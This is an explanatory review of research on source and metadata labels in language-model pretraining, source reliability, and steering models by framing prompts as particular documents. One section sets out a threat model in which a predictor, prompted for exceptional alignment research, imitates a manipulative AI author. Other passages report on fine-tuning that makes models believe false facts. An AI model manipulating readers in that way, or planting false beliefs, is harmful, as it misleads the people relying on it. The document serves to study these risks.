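Web addresses also occur in ordinary training text, so an ordinary model can learn what tends to follow them. It just has weaker evidence to learn from. Wikipedia is the largest single site in MeCo's main training collection, with 0.256% of the documents. Suppose that, in unlabelled training data, the address "en.wikipedia.org" opens one in 1,000 Wikipedia pages and one in 10,000 other pages (invented figures). Bayes' rule then gives

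p(Wikipedia | address) = (0.00256 × 0.001) / (0.00256 × 0.001 + 0.99744 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.025

The address makes Wikipedia about ten times as probable, but the ideal prediction still gives it only 2.5% of the weight. In MeCo's labelled data, the address was always correct, so the same rule gives the source it names a probability of 1.

Castillo and colleagues argue that labels also make a model easier to control. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can put an ordinary model into what they call a "Reddit mode". If the source is given as an input, the mixture formula in principle reduces to p(next | text so far, source), and the style of the text can't change the source.

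That argument leaves open how a model trained on correct labels will continue Reddit slang under a Wikipedia label, because its training data contains almost no such text. Castillo and colleagues try to fix this by splicing together segments of training documents, so that the preceding text is a poor guide to what comes next and the labels are a better one. Their labels are 844 groups of sparse-autoencoder features describing the next segment. A separate network processes the labels, and the main model can use that network's output but can't change it. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model was easier to steer than comparable open models steered with prompts or added directions, and it resisted prompts optimised to counter the steering.

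*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 196 billion parameters, trained on documents that each followed a line stating the content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was also trained to predict these labels. After that, as in MeCo, the loss covered only the document. The method is therefore practical at this scale, but one finished model's scores can't show how much the labels contributed.

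### Which labels speed up training

Two studies from EPFL compared types of label by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web pages selected for educational value. Both studies put the label between two special markers. Instead of adding a cooldown at the end of training, they left the markers with nothing between them for a random 10% of the data.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) tested three labels: the full web address, a score for educational quality, and a topic and format. The topics and formats came from *Organize the Web*, which has 24 of each. Only the address sped up training. With five worked examples per question, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for a model trained without labels. It matched that model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Without worked examples,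 the two models scored almost the same (46.9% and 46.7%).

They also trained a model with MeCo's own recipe and found no gain (46.7% with examples). They note that their data, model and test software differed from those in the original study. Together, the studies support a small benefit from web addresses, but it depends on details that nobody has identified.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that labels other than URLs can help if they are detailed enough. The table shows the average benchmark scores with each label placed before or after the text. When the label comes after the text, the model has to predict it as an extra task. The model trained without labels averaged 46.7%.

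| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality in three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality to one decimal place | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |

These differences are small. The researchers averaged three runs for every setting that beat the ordinary model, which reduces the noise in those figures, but the ordinary model's figure appears to come from a single run.

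A full address also contains information beyond the source. A Wikipedia address ends with the article's title, which includes words that will soon appear in the text. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues think addresses lower the training loss so quickly because the model can copy these words. With only the domain before each document, the average was 47.2%, so the domain alone produced about half of the full address's gain. The rest presumably came from the path, which mostly reflects topic.

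Some of the benefit doesn't require information about the document. When the researchers put the same five new, meaningless tokens before every document, the average rose to 47.1%, although these tokens could not identify the source. The attention they received in the last layer still varied with the quality of the text, but showed no clear separation by topic or format.

Attention was also a poor indicator of usefulness elsewhere in the study. The "https://" part of a URL received much of the attention, but a model trained with only that part did no better than the ordinary model.

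### Amplifying a label

Topic and format labels from the fixed list didn't speed up training, but they were the most effective for steering. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used a technique called classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the label *c* and exaggerates the difference. Each possible next token gets the weight

p(next | x) · [p(next | x, c) / p(next | x)]^γ

and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(c | x, next) / p(c | x), which is how much the token would raise the probability that the document has the label. With γ = 1, this evidence counts once, as in ordinary labelled prediction. With γ = 2, it counts twice. If a word has a probability of 0.02 without the label and 0.06 with it, γ = 2 gives it a weight of 0.02 × 3² = 0.18 before rescaling.

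The researchers had the models continue 50 prompts on history and 50 on health, mostly with γ = 1.5. GPT-4o scored the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. Each cell below gives the score without a label, then the score with the label amplified.

| Prompts and label | Label-trained model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| History, britannica.com | 5.70 → 6.73 | 4.88 → 6.45 |
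| History, topic and format | 5.35 → 7.15 | 5.19 → 6.04 |
| History, top quality score | 5.36 → 6.45 | 5.52 → 7.04 |
| Health, medicalxpress.com | 8.19 → 8.70 | 7.98 → 8.12 |
| Health, topic and format | 8.01 → 9.07 | 7.75 → 7.66 |
| Health, top quality score | 8.20 → 8.69 | 8.37 → 8.09 |

The Britannica address helped the ordinary model more than the label-trained model, and raised the ordinary model's score to 5.60 even without amplification. This fits the toxicity result and suggests that multiple-choice benchmarks understate how much an address affects an ordinary model. Training with labels made the clearest difference for topic and format, which ordinary web pages rarely state as labels.

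The scores are noisy, since the ordinary model without a label should score the same in all three history rows but ranges from 4.88 to 5.52. GPT-4o also judged the quality of the continuations, not whether they had the requested format. The published examples suggest that the labels affect topic more than format. With the label "Fashion & Beauty" and "Personal Blog" amplified at γ = 4, the model explained that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry". The text was about fashion but had none of a blog's first-person voice. However, Reddit's address produced a chattier answer to "Paris is known for" than the New York Times's did, which is some evidence of a change in register.

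### Probes on label-trained models

If labels help a model to organise its knowledge, its activations might encode more about a document even when no label is present. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tested this with probes for three properties:

- **Topic:** 20,000 web pages in 20 categories.
- **Quality:** 15,000 web pages in three levels.
- **Authorship:** 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers.

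They left the label space empty and took the activation at each document's 100th token, or at the last token in shorter documents. The ordinary model had the lowest accuracy on all three properties. Models trained with web addresses were among the best for authorship and quality. For topic, the best results came from several unrelated kinds of label.

These probes were small three-layer neural networks, not linear classifiers, so their success doesn't show that quality or authorship is a direction in the model's activations. But every model had the same kind of probe, so the comparison between models does show that training with labels made these properties easier for this kind of probe to extract.

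Some of the advantage was to be expected, because the probe's quality levels are rounded versions of the fine-grained scores that preceded most of one model's training documents. That model was therefore trained on almost the same distinction. Authorship is a fairer test, since no model had author labels and all the articles come from one newspaper. It is also the closest of the three to register, although newspaper writers often keep to particular subjects, so a probe could use topic to identify the author. None of the probes tested format, even though it was one of the labels.

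### Learning which source to trust

Source labels could also affect how much a model learns from a text. A fact from Wikipedia helps a model predict many other documents, while a claim from 4chan often doesn't. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tests whether a model can learn this difference and apply it to new claims.

Researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about famous people, each of whom had a random string as an alias. Definitions linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz is Cleopatra", and began with one of two tags, each also a random string. In the first stage, the model also trained on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with these answers, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions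 with the unreliable tag always conflicted with the answers.

The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people, so nothing in it indicated which tag to believe. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference came from how much it used them to answer questions.

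The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second. They found it in Pythia models with about one billion parameters or more and in Llama-2 7B. The effect disappeared when the first-stage tags were unrelated to reliability.

When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. This doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to treat the reliable tag as a sign of reliability, so the gap between the original two tags could come partly from the model learning to discount definitions with the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, and it reversed when they combined the two stages.

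A possible mechanism involves the gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model's weights. If a definition has gradient g_d and a related question has gradient g_q, a small training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

−η · (g_d · g_q)

Training on a definition helps the model answer the matching question more when the gradients for the two are more closely aligned. After the first stage, before the model had trained on the new definitions or their questions, the gradients for new definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with those for the matching questions. This explains how the tag could affect learning, but not why the first stage produced the alignment.

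The model doesn't seem to look up the tag when it answers. When the tag came before the alias in the definitions, linear probes on the model's activations during a question could not identify which tag the alias's definition had carried. The probes succeeded when the alias came first, but the learning effect appeared with either order. A source label can therefore have a lasting effect on what a model learned even when a linear probe cannot detect the label in the model's activations.

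*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this result as inference to an explanation, where the source's reliability is the hypothesis and facts from earlier training are the evidence. This interpretation fits the behaviour well, but it is compatible with the gradient account and doesn't predict anything different here.

### Warnings and tags in later studies

Later studies have mostly used explicit warnings instead of repeating the two-tag design, with less encouraging results. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on documents with clear signs that they were false made a model more likely to believe their claims, even though it could easily spot the disclaimer when asked. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, likewise found that training on documents that flag a claim as false can make models believe it. According to a news account, *LLMs believe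 false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents appeared to come from a debunked conspiracy website.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the two-tag experiment, because the model in that experiment saw thousands of examples of what each tag meant for other facts. A model fine-tuned on a few documents with a disclaimer gets no such practice. But its original training should already have included plenty of evidence about conspiracy websites, so the persistence of their claims is a reason to doubt that ordinary training produces strong distrust of bad sources.

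One framing that did work, in *Believe It or Not*, was an instruction before the training documents to pretend that a false set of facts was true. After researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer acted on those facts. The instruction apparently worked like a source label in MeCo, tying the text to a condition that was absent at test time.

Models also misjudge sources within a single prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model four-option questions along with a prediction from a source of stated reliability *r*. If the source's errors fall evenly on the other three options, Bayes' rule changes the log-odds of the predicted option, relative to any other, by

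ln[r / ((1 − r)/3)]

This is zero at 25% reliability and strongly negative near 0%. Both models still moved towards the predicted answer at 25%, and even at 0%. They moved further towards it at 1% than at 5%. *The SMeL Test* (2025) is a media literacy benchmark on which recent models also did poorly. It suggests training with source labels as a possible remedy.

Training can make a model trust a label in the prompt, even when it shouldn't. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to accept statements inside a "facts" tag. The original model held to a false statement in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained models did so in 47–55%. In the original model's activations, a measure of how strongly it registered a statement as false gave similar values inside the tag (1.46) and outside it (1.74). After training, this signal was much weaker for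 false statements in general and almost absent for those inside the tag.

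## Conditioning a predictor by framing its prompt

Most people who use a language model can influence it only through the prompt, because they can't retrain it with source labels or add directions to its activations. Framing means writing a prompt so that it looks like the opening of a particular kind of document. For example, a user might put a journal's name, a title and the heading "Abstract" above a question about vaccines. If the model has learned how journal articles continue, its answer should read like one, but it is much less clear whether the answer will be as accurate as a good article.

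### Choosing the document

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes framing as an approach to AI safety. It treats a pretrained model (one trained only to predict text) as a predictor of what a recording process, called the model's "camera", will pick up. Events in the world affect what people write online, and developers scrape and filter that writing into a training set. A very good predictor would need some model of all these steps.

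On this view, a prompt is an observation, and the output is a prediction of what would follow it. The user tries to choose an observation that would probably be followed by something useful. The main example is research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A user would write the opening of a document that seems likely to come from capable human researchers, and let the model continue it. Hubinger and colleagues prefer this to asking the model to act as an AI assistant, because a prediction of what an AI system would write is only as safe as the system being predicted.

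Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple form of this framing on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report:" before the title, naming an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, then described its contents in general terms without solving anything. They point out that the output doesn't show whether this was the model's best attempt. They had also used a future date as a similar example, but removed it after further tests because the effect wasn't clearly real.

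### Observations and facts

A prompt can establish that a text exists, but not that the text is true. Hubinger and colleagues explain this with the example of a diamond in a vault. The user wants to tell the predictor that the diamond is still there, but can only tell it that a camera shows a diamond. The camera would also show a diamond if a thief had put a screen displaying one in front of it.

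A journal header has the same weakness. The user wants the model to treat the text as a study by competent researchers, but the prompt only contains text under a journal's name. That text could be a real article, a student exercise, a parody or something a person typed to get an answer from a language model. An ideal predictor would weigh all these explanations, and its answer would depend on what other information it had. For example, a predictor given the news that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area might infer a move back home to family, but if it also had the information that Hubinger grew up there, it would need another explanation, such as an earthquake.

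Adding observations to a prompt can rule out some explanations for its text. A post titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be serious or an April Fools' joke. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding detailed reviews, news coverage and evidence that the post was still online on other days. A web address and date would help more if the model had been trained with such labels, as in MeCo. But someone could have faked any of these observations.

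### The inferred author

Framing a prompt to get unusually good work can also change who the likely author is. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game was more likely to have been played by a computer. The same could happen with research. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems write 1% of the texts on a topic, and that a text by an AI is 1,000 times as likely to be outstanding as a text by a human. The odds that an outstanding text has an AI author are then 0.01/0.99 × 1,000, or about 10 to 1.

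Hubinger and colleagues consider this the main danger of their proposal. If the most likely source of an astonishing alignment solution is an AI trying to manipulate its readers, a good predictor will write what that AI would write. The predictor could do harm this way even if it were much less capable than the AI it was predicting.

In one example, an older GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, wrote an article on the future of AI and ended it by crediting "an AI writer". When the researchers put "This article was written by" at the start, the model filled in "Sophia", which is also the name of a well-known robot. This is thin evidence, because OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

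Possible ways to make a model less likely to predict AI-written text include training it only on older text, removing AI-written text from the training data, and describing an event in the prompt that would have held back AI development. None of these is guaranteed to work. A sufficiently capable AI could have faked anything in the prompt, so no frame can lower the probability of a fake below the probability the model already assigns to such an AI existing. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting is safe only for work that humans could plausibly have produced.

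### Doubts about the inference

The proposal assumes that a model infers the circumstances that produced a text, but sceptics doubt this. Hubinger and colleagues list several other accounts, including a loose collection of heuristics, a model of which tokens follow which, and a simulator of various human characters. They also concede that a model known only to have been trained on prediction could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the most valuable frames describe documents that have never existed. Models that predict ordinary text equally well could respond to those frames very differently.

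Their own tests, which asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, gave mixed results. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, as it might if it inferred where text came from. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of success in the US midterm elections when the report was dated to a year without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. The Gemma and Qwen models that moved towards a source's answer even when its stated reliability was 0% failed at a much simpler inference.

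There is better evidence that models behave in a Bayesian way on average. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fitted a Bayesian formula to the answers that small chat models gave to yes-or-no questions after up to 128 examples in the prompt. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the main model's probabilities. However, the formula fits averages better than individual answers, so this result doesn't establish that the model does the Bayesian calculation on each prompt.

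Simple framing only requires a model to be sensitive to document type, and there is plenty of evidence that models are. There is much weaker evidence that models infer the events behind a document, which the full proposal also requires.

### A header against the body

Even an ideal predictor will abandon a frame if the rest of the prompt contradicts it. Suppose a prompt has a journal header, but the text below it is in the style of a forum post. Journal articles and forum posts are equally likely to begin with. The header is 1,000 times as common on journal articles, and each token of the body is on average 1.2 times as likely in a forum post (invented figures). After *n* tokens of the body, the log-odds in favour of a journal article are

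ln(1,000) − n · ln(1.2) ≈ 6.91 − 0.182n

| Tokens of forum style | Odds, journal to forum | Probability of journal article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 162 to 1 | 99.4% |
| 20 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 30 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 38 | 0.98 to 1 | 49% |
| 50 | 0.11 to 1 | 10% |

The body outweighs the header after 38 tokens, or about two sentences. If the header had ten times the weight, the body would need only 13 more tokens to outweigh it.

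This calculation wrongly assumes that the tokens are independent once the document type is known. Someone who has written "lol" once is likely to write it again, so the second "lol" adds less evidence than the first. The whole passage could also be a single quotation, such as a forum post quoted in a journal article on online speech.

Suppose one in 200 journal articles has a long quotation of this kind at this point, and every token inside the quotation is as likely as it would be on a forum. However long the passage gets, it can then lower the odds in favour of a journal article by a factor of at most about 200, from 1,000:1 to about 5:1. The next word will probably still be slang, because the quotation hasn't ended. The header can therefore determine the model's estimate of the document type and still have little effect on the style of the next sentence.

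*Belief Dynamics* has a simpler way to allow for evidence that loses force:

log-odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1 − α)

Here *b* is the starting log-odds, *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, γ is the weight of the evidence, α sets how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks, and a · m is the effect of steering with strength *m*. The formula was meant for whole examples, so applying it to the tokens above is an extrapolation. With α = 0, the body overtakes the header at 38 tokens, as before. With α = 0.25 it takes about 130 tokens, and with α = 0.5 about 1,400. The steering term doesn't grow with *N*, so a long enough body would outweigh steering too.

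The model's output also becomes part of the document's body, so an early drift towards forum style tends to continue. A user who wants an article can therefore write the question, and perhaps the first line of the answer, in the style of an article.

### Three ways for a frame to fail

Judging a frame by the model's output mixes up what kind of document the model detected with how that affected the answer. Reading the document type from the activations could help separate the two.

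Bigelow and colleagues have come closest to providing one, with probes that track a story's genre and emotions sentence by sentence. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose again when the hero rescued the creatures trapped there. Steering the model towards a concept moved the ratings in that direction. They had to correct the raw probe outputs with a fitted curve to read them on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe for journal articles would need the same correction, fitted on prompts like the ones people actually write. Researchers could then take readings at the end of the header and every 50 tokens after it to see how fast the frame fades.

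A frame can fail because the model doesn't represent it at all. A low probe reading right after the header would suggest this, while a high reading that later falls would suggest that the body had outweighed the header. But a probe trained on passages from the middle of articles might give a low reading for a header that the model does use, or a high reading because of the word "Journal" when the header doesn't affect the model's predictions.

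To check whether a frame works, researchers could test 100 opening paragraphs under each of three headers, one from a journal, one from a forum and one made of unrelated words. They would measure the probability of two fixed continuations, one in journal style and one in forum style. If the ratio of the two probabilities is the same under every header, the frame isn't working, regardless of what a probe detects in the activations.

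A model might instead represent the frame as an imitation, such as fiction, a test question or a made-up article from the future. A feature for journal articles would probably be active on a good parody too, because the layout and vocabulary are the same. Some evaluation-awareness probes had a similar problem and mostly detected layout. To detect whether a model distinguishes real articles from fake ones, researchers would need to train a probe on pairs of real and fake articles with the same topics and layout, then test it on new kinds of fakes. Even a successful probe could miss a type of imitation absent from its training data.

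Hubinger and colleagues describe a training method that would allow a more direct check. Developers would insert tags containing the web address and date at random points in the training documents. A user could then open a tag after the prompt and read the probabilities the model gives to different addresses and dates. If the model assigns a supposed medical article the address of a humour site, the frame has failed. With an ordinary model, a rough substitute is to end the passage and let the model complete "This text first appeared in". Researchers could repeat this after changing only the article's date, moving it past the end of the training data.

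The model may also represent the frame correctly but change only the style of its answer. A document-type probe can't detect this failure, because retracted and sound articles are both journal articles. A probe for correctness might help, but the medical probes trained on textbook prose lost about a third of their advantage over chance when the register changed. The best check is to ask questions with known answers under several frames, reduce every answer to a bare name or number, and mark them all the same way. Several studies have done something close to this.

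### "According to Wikipedia"

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to factual questions. To measure the effect on wording, they calculated the share of 25-character stretches in the output that also occur in Wikipedia. Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%, and random documents from the Pile scored 17%.

The table shows results for ChatGPT. The overlap figures are for Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and the last column is for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the expected one.

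| Instruction | Overlap with Wikipedia | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| Claim to have found a direct quote on Wikipedia | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |
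| Use information from GitHub | 28.2% | 32.4% | 74.3% |

The source name clearly affected the wording, and asking for Reddit instead of Wikipedia lowered the overlap by up to 10 points. The effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent, except that the promise of a direct quote made answers much worse while slightly raising the overlap. This is the pattern to expect when a model responds to a frame mainly by changing its style.

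The experiment's design may have limited the gain in accuracy, because ChatGPT answered these questions first and explained its answers afterwards. The researchers measured overlap only in the explanation, so the more Wikipedia-like text came too late to help with the answer. ChatGPT's small gains may also not be typical, since accuracy rose more in another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, by 21% of its original value on Natural Questions and 5% on TriviaQA.

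In a manual check, Weller and colleagues found made-up content in 20% of the outputs with the lowest overlap with Wikipedia and 6% of those with the highest. But easy questions about famous subjects may produce both more quotation and fewer errors, so this doesn't show that asking for quotation prevents errors. With the Wikipedia instruction, one model's explanation contained more text from Wikipedia than without it, but the model still completed Smokey Bear's slogan incorrectly, as "Only you can remember".

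### Stories about the future

In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) tested framing prompts as fiction. In spring 2023, they asked ChatGPT-4 about the 2022 Academy Awards, which took place after its training data ended in September 2021. In some prompts, they asked directly who was most likely to win. In others, they asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Research assistants ran each prompt 100 times.

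| Award | Correct when asked directly | Correct in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

These figures greatly overstate the story's advantage, because ChatGPT-4 often refused the direct question or named several people. For Best Actor, it gave a single name in only 26 of the 100 direct trials. 19 of those names were correct, so its accuracy was 73% when it gave one name, compared with 19% across all direct trials. The story still did better, but much of its advantage came from getting the model to give a single name. With ChatGPT-3.5, the story led the model to name the same losing nominee for Best Supporting Actor in 83% of trials. The table also covers only five forecasts, since repeating a prompt 100 times doesn't add new ones.

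Pham and Cunningham also asked the model for a speech in which Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, looks back on a year of inflation that came after the model's training data. The figures in the speech were closer to what American consumers had expected than to actual inflation. They were less accurate when the speaker was an unnamed economics professor instead of Powell. Adding Russia's invasion of Ukraine to the prompt also made the forecasts worse. These results would make sense if the model was writing a plausible speech from 2021 material, but they are hard to reconcile with careful inference about the state of the economy.

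In a later and larger test, story framing did worse than asking directly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with the same news summaries in both versions of the prompt. In the direct version, the models acted as expert forecasters and gave a probability. In the story version, they wrote a script set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discuss their prediction.

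Lu evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Direct | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
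| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

The story made 11 of the 12 models worse, all except Qwen3-235B. On a second set of 130 questions, it made 10 of the 12 worse. In the story version, the two Claude models gave about a 50% probability to events that happened about 80% of the time.

Lu's result is better evidence than the Academy Awards result because it covers hundreds of separate events and refusals were rare. But it doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the story prompt also changed the date, introduced real people and stated that they never get predictions wrong. The direct prompt also used a frame, casting the model as an expert. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

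### Matching a register on request

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the text a model produces under a frame matches human writing. They used seven open models trained to follow instructions, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and texts from five registers: conversation, research papers, how-to articles, short fiction and BBC news.

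The researchers described each situation to the model without showing it any of the original human text. For fiction, the prompt described an online creative writing forum and included a story idea from a real user. They then measured each human and machine text, about 400 tokens long, on 67 features that Biber had used to compare registers, such as the frequency of past-tense verbs.

They compared whole collections of texts instead of averages, because a model can match an average and still write every text the same way. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, starts from a similarity score for each pair of texts:

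MMD² = average similarity within human texts + average similarity within model texts − 2 × average similarity across the two

The distance is zero when the two collections match. Two samples of 600 human texts from the same register differed by at most about 0.0025. Every model's texts were further than that from the human texts in every register, and the gap was especially large for conversation.

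The models used longer words than human writers in all five registers. With few exceptions, they used more nouns formed from other words, such as "development", and fewer past-tense verbs. Their conversations were less involved than real ones on Biber's scale, which separates personal interaction from conveying information. In four of the registers, their texts varied less than human texts.

Including one to three human-written examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. Llama 3.1 8B improved a lot on fiction and news, but on conversation it did better with one example than with two or three. Rewording the conversation prompt changed the models' distances from human writing but not their ranking. Larger models were not reliably closer to human writing, and the best model depended on the register. Qwen models came closest on conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B came closest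 on research papers and how-to articles.

The models may have represented the register accurately and still written in their usual manner. Nieth and colleagues measured only the output, so their results can't rule this out. A useful next step would be to probe the same models' activations on the same prompts.

### Frames inside a chat assistant

Nearly all the models that people use have had further training as chat assistants, so they are no longer pure predictors of documents. In a common method, people rate the model's responses, and training favours responses with high ratings while a penalty limits how far the model can drift from its original predictions. The ideal result is

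p_chat(response) ∝ p_original(response) · exp(r / β)

where *r* is the response's rating and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a forum header makes the original model favour a slangy answer over a polished one by 5 to 1. If the polished answer's rating is higher by 2β, training multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. The chat model now favours the polished answer by about 1.5 to 1. A probe could correctly read "forum" throughout, because the model has registered the frame and the training has overridden it.

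Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may be just another way to condition a predictor, but they are unsure whether the resulting model is still well described as one. Nieth and colleagues propose that instruction training gives models lasting habits of style. They found that Apertus 70B was closer to human writing than Llama 3.3 70B in every register except conversation. Apertus's developers used about 4 million instruction examples, while Llama's used over 10 million. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence. Nieth and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which a Llama model without instruction training was much closer to human writing. In that study, the models continued a passage of human text, so the prompt already contained the right register.

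Chat training can also make some frames more effective. Weller and colleagues compared an 11-billion-parameter T5 model with a version trained to follow instructions. Asking for information from Wikipedia barely changed how much the original model's output overlapped with Wikipedia, but it roughly doubled the overlap for the instruction-trained version. So "According to Wikipedia" seems to work as a request the model has learned to follow, rather than as the opening of a familiar kind of document.

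A chat model receives the user's text between markers that show who is speaking, so a journal header in a user's message is part of a conversation, like the newspaper article pasted into a forum thread. Nieth and colleagues' fiction prompt started the model's reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:". That phrase is typical of a chatbot and rare on a creative writing forum, so it may have pushed the stories towards an assistant's usual style. Researchers could measure this by running the same prompts with and without the phrase, on both the original and the chat version of a model, and comparing the probe readings and the texts.
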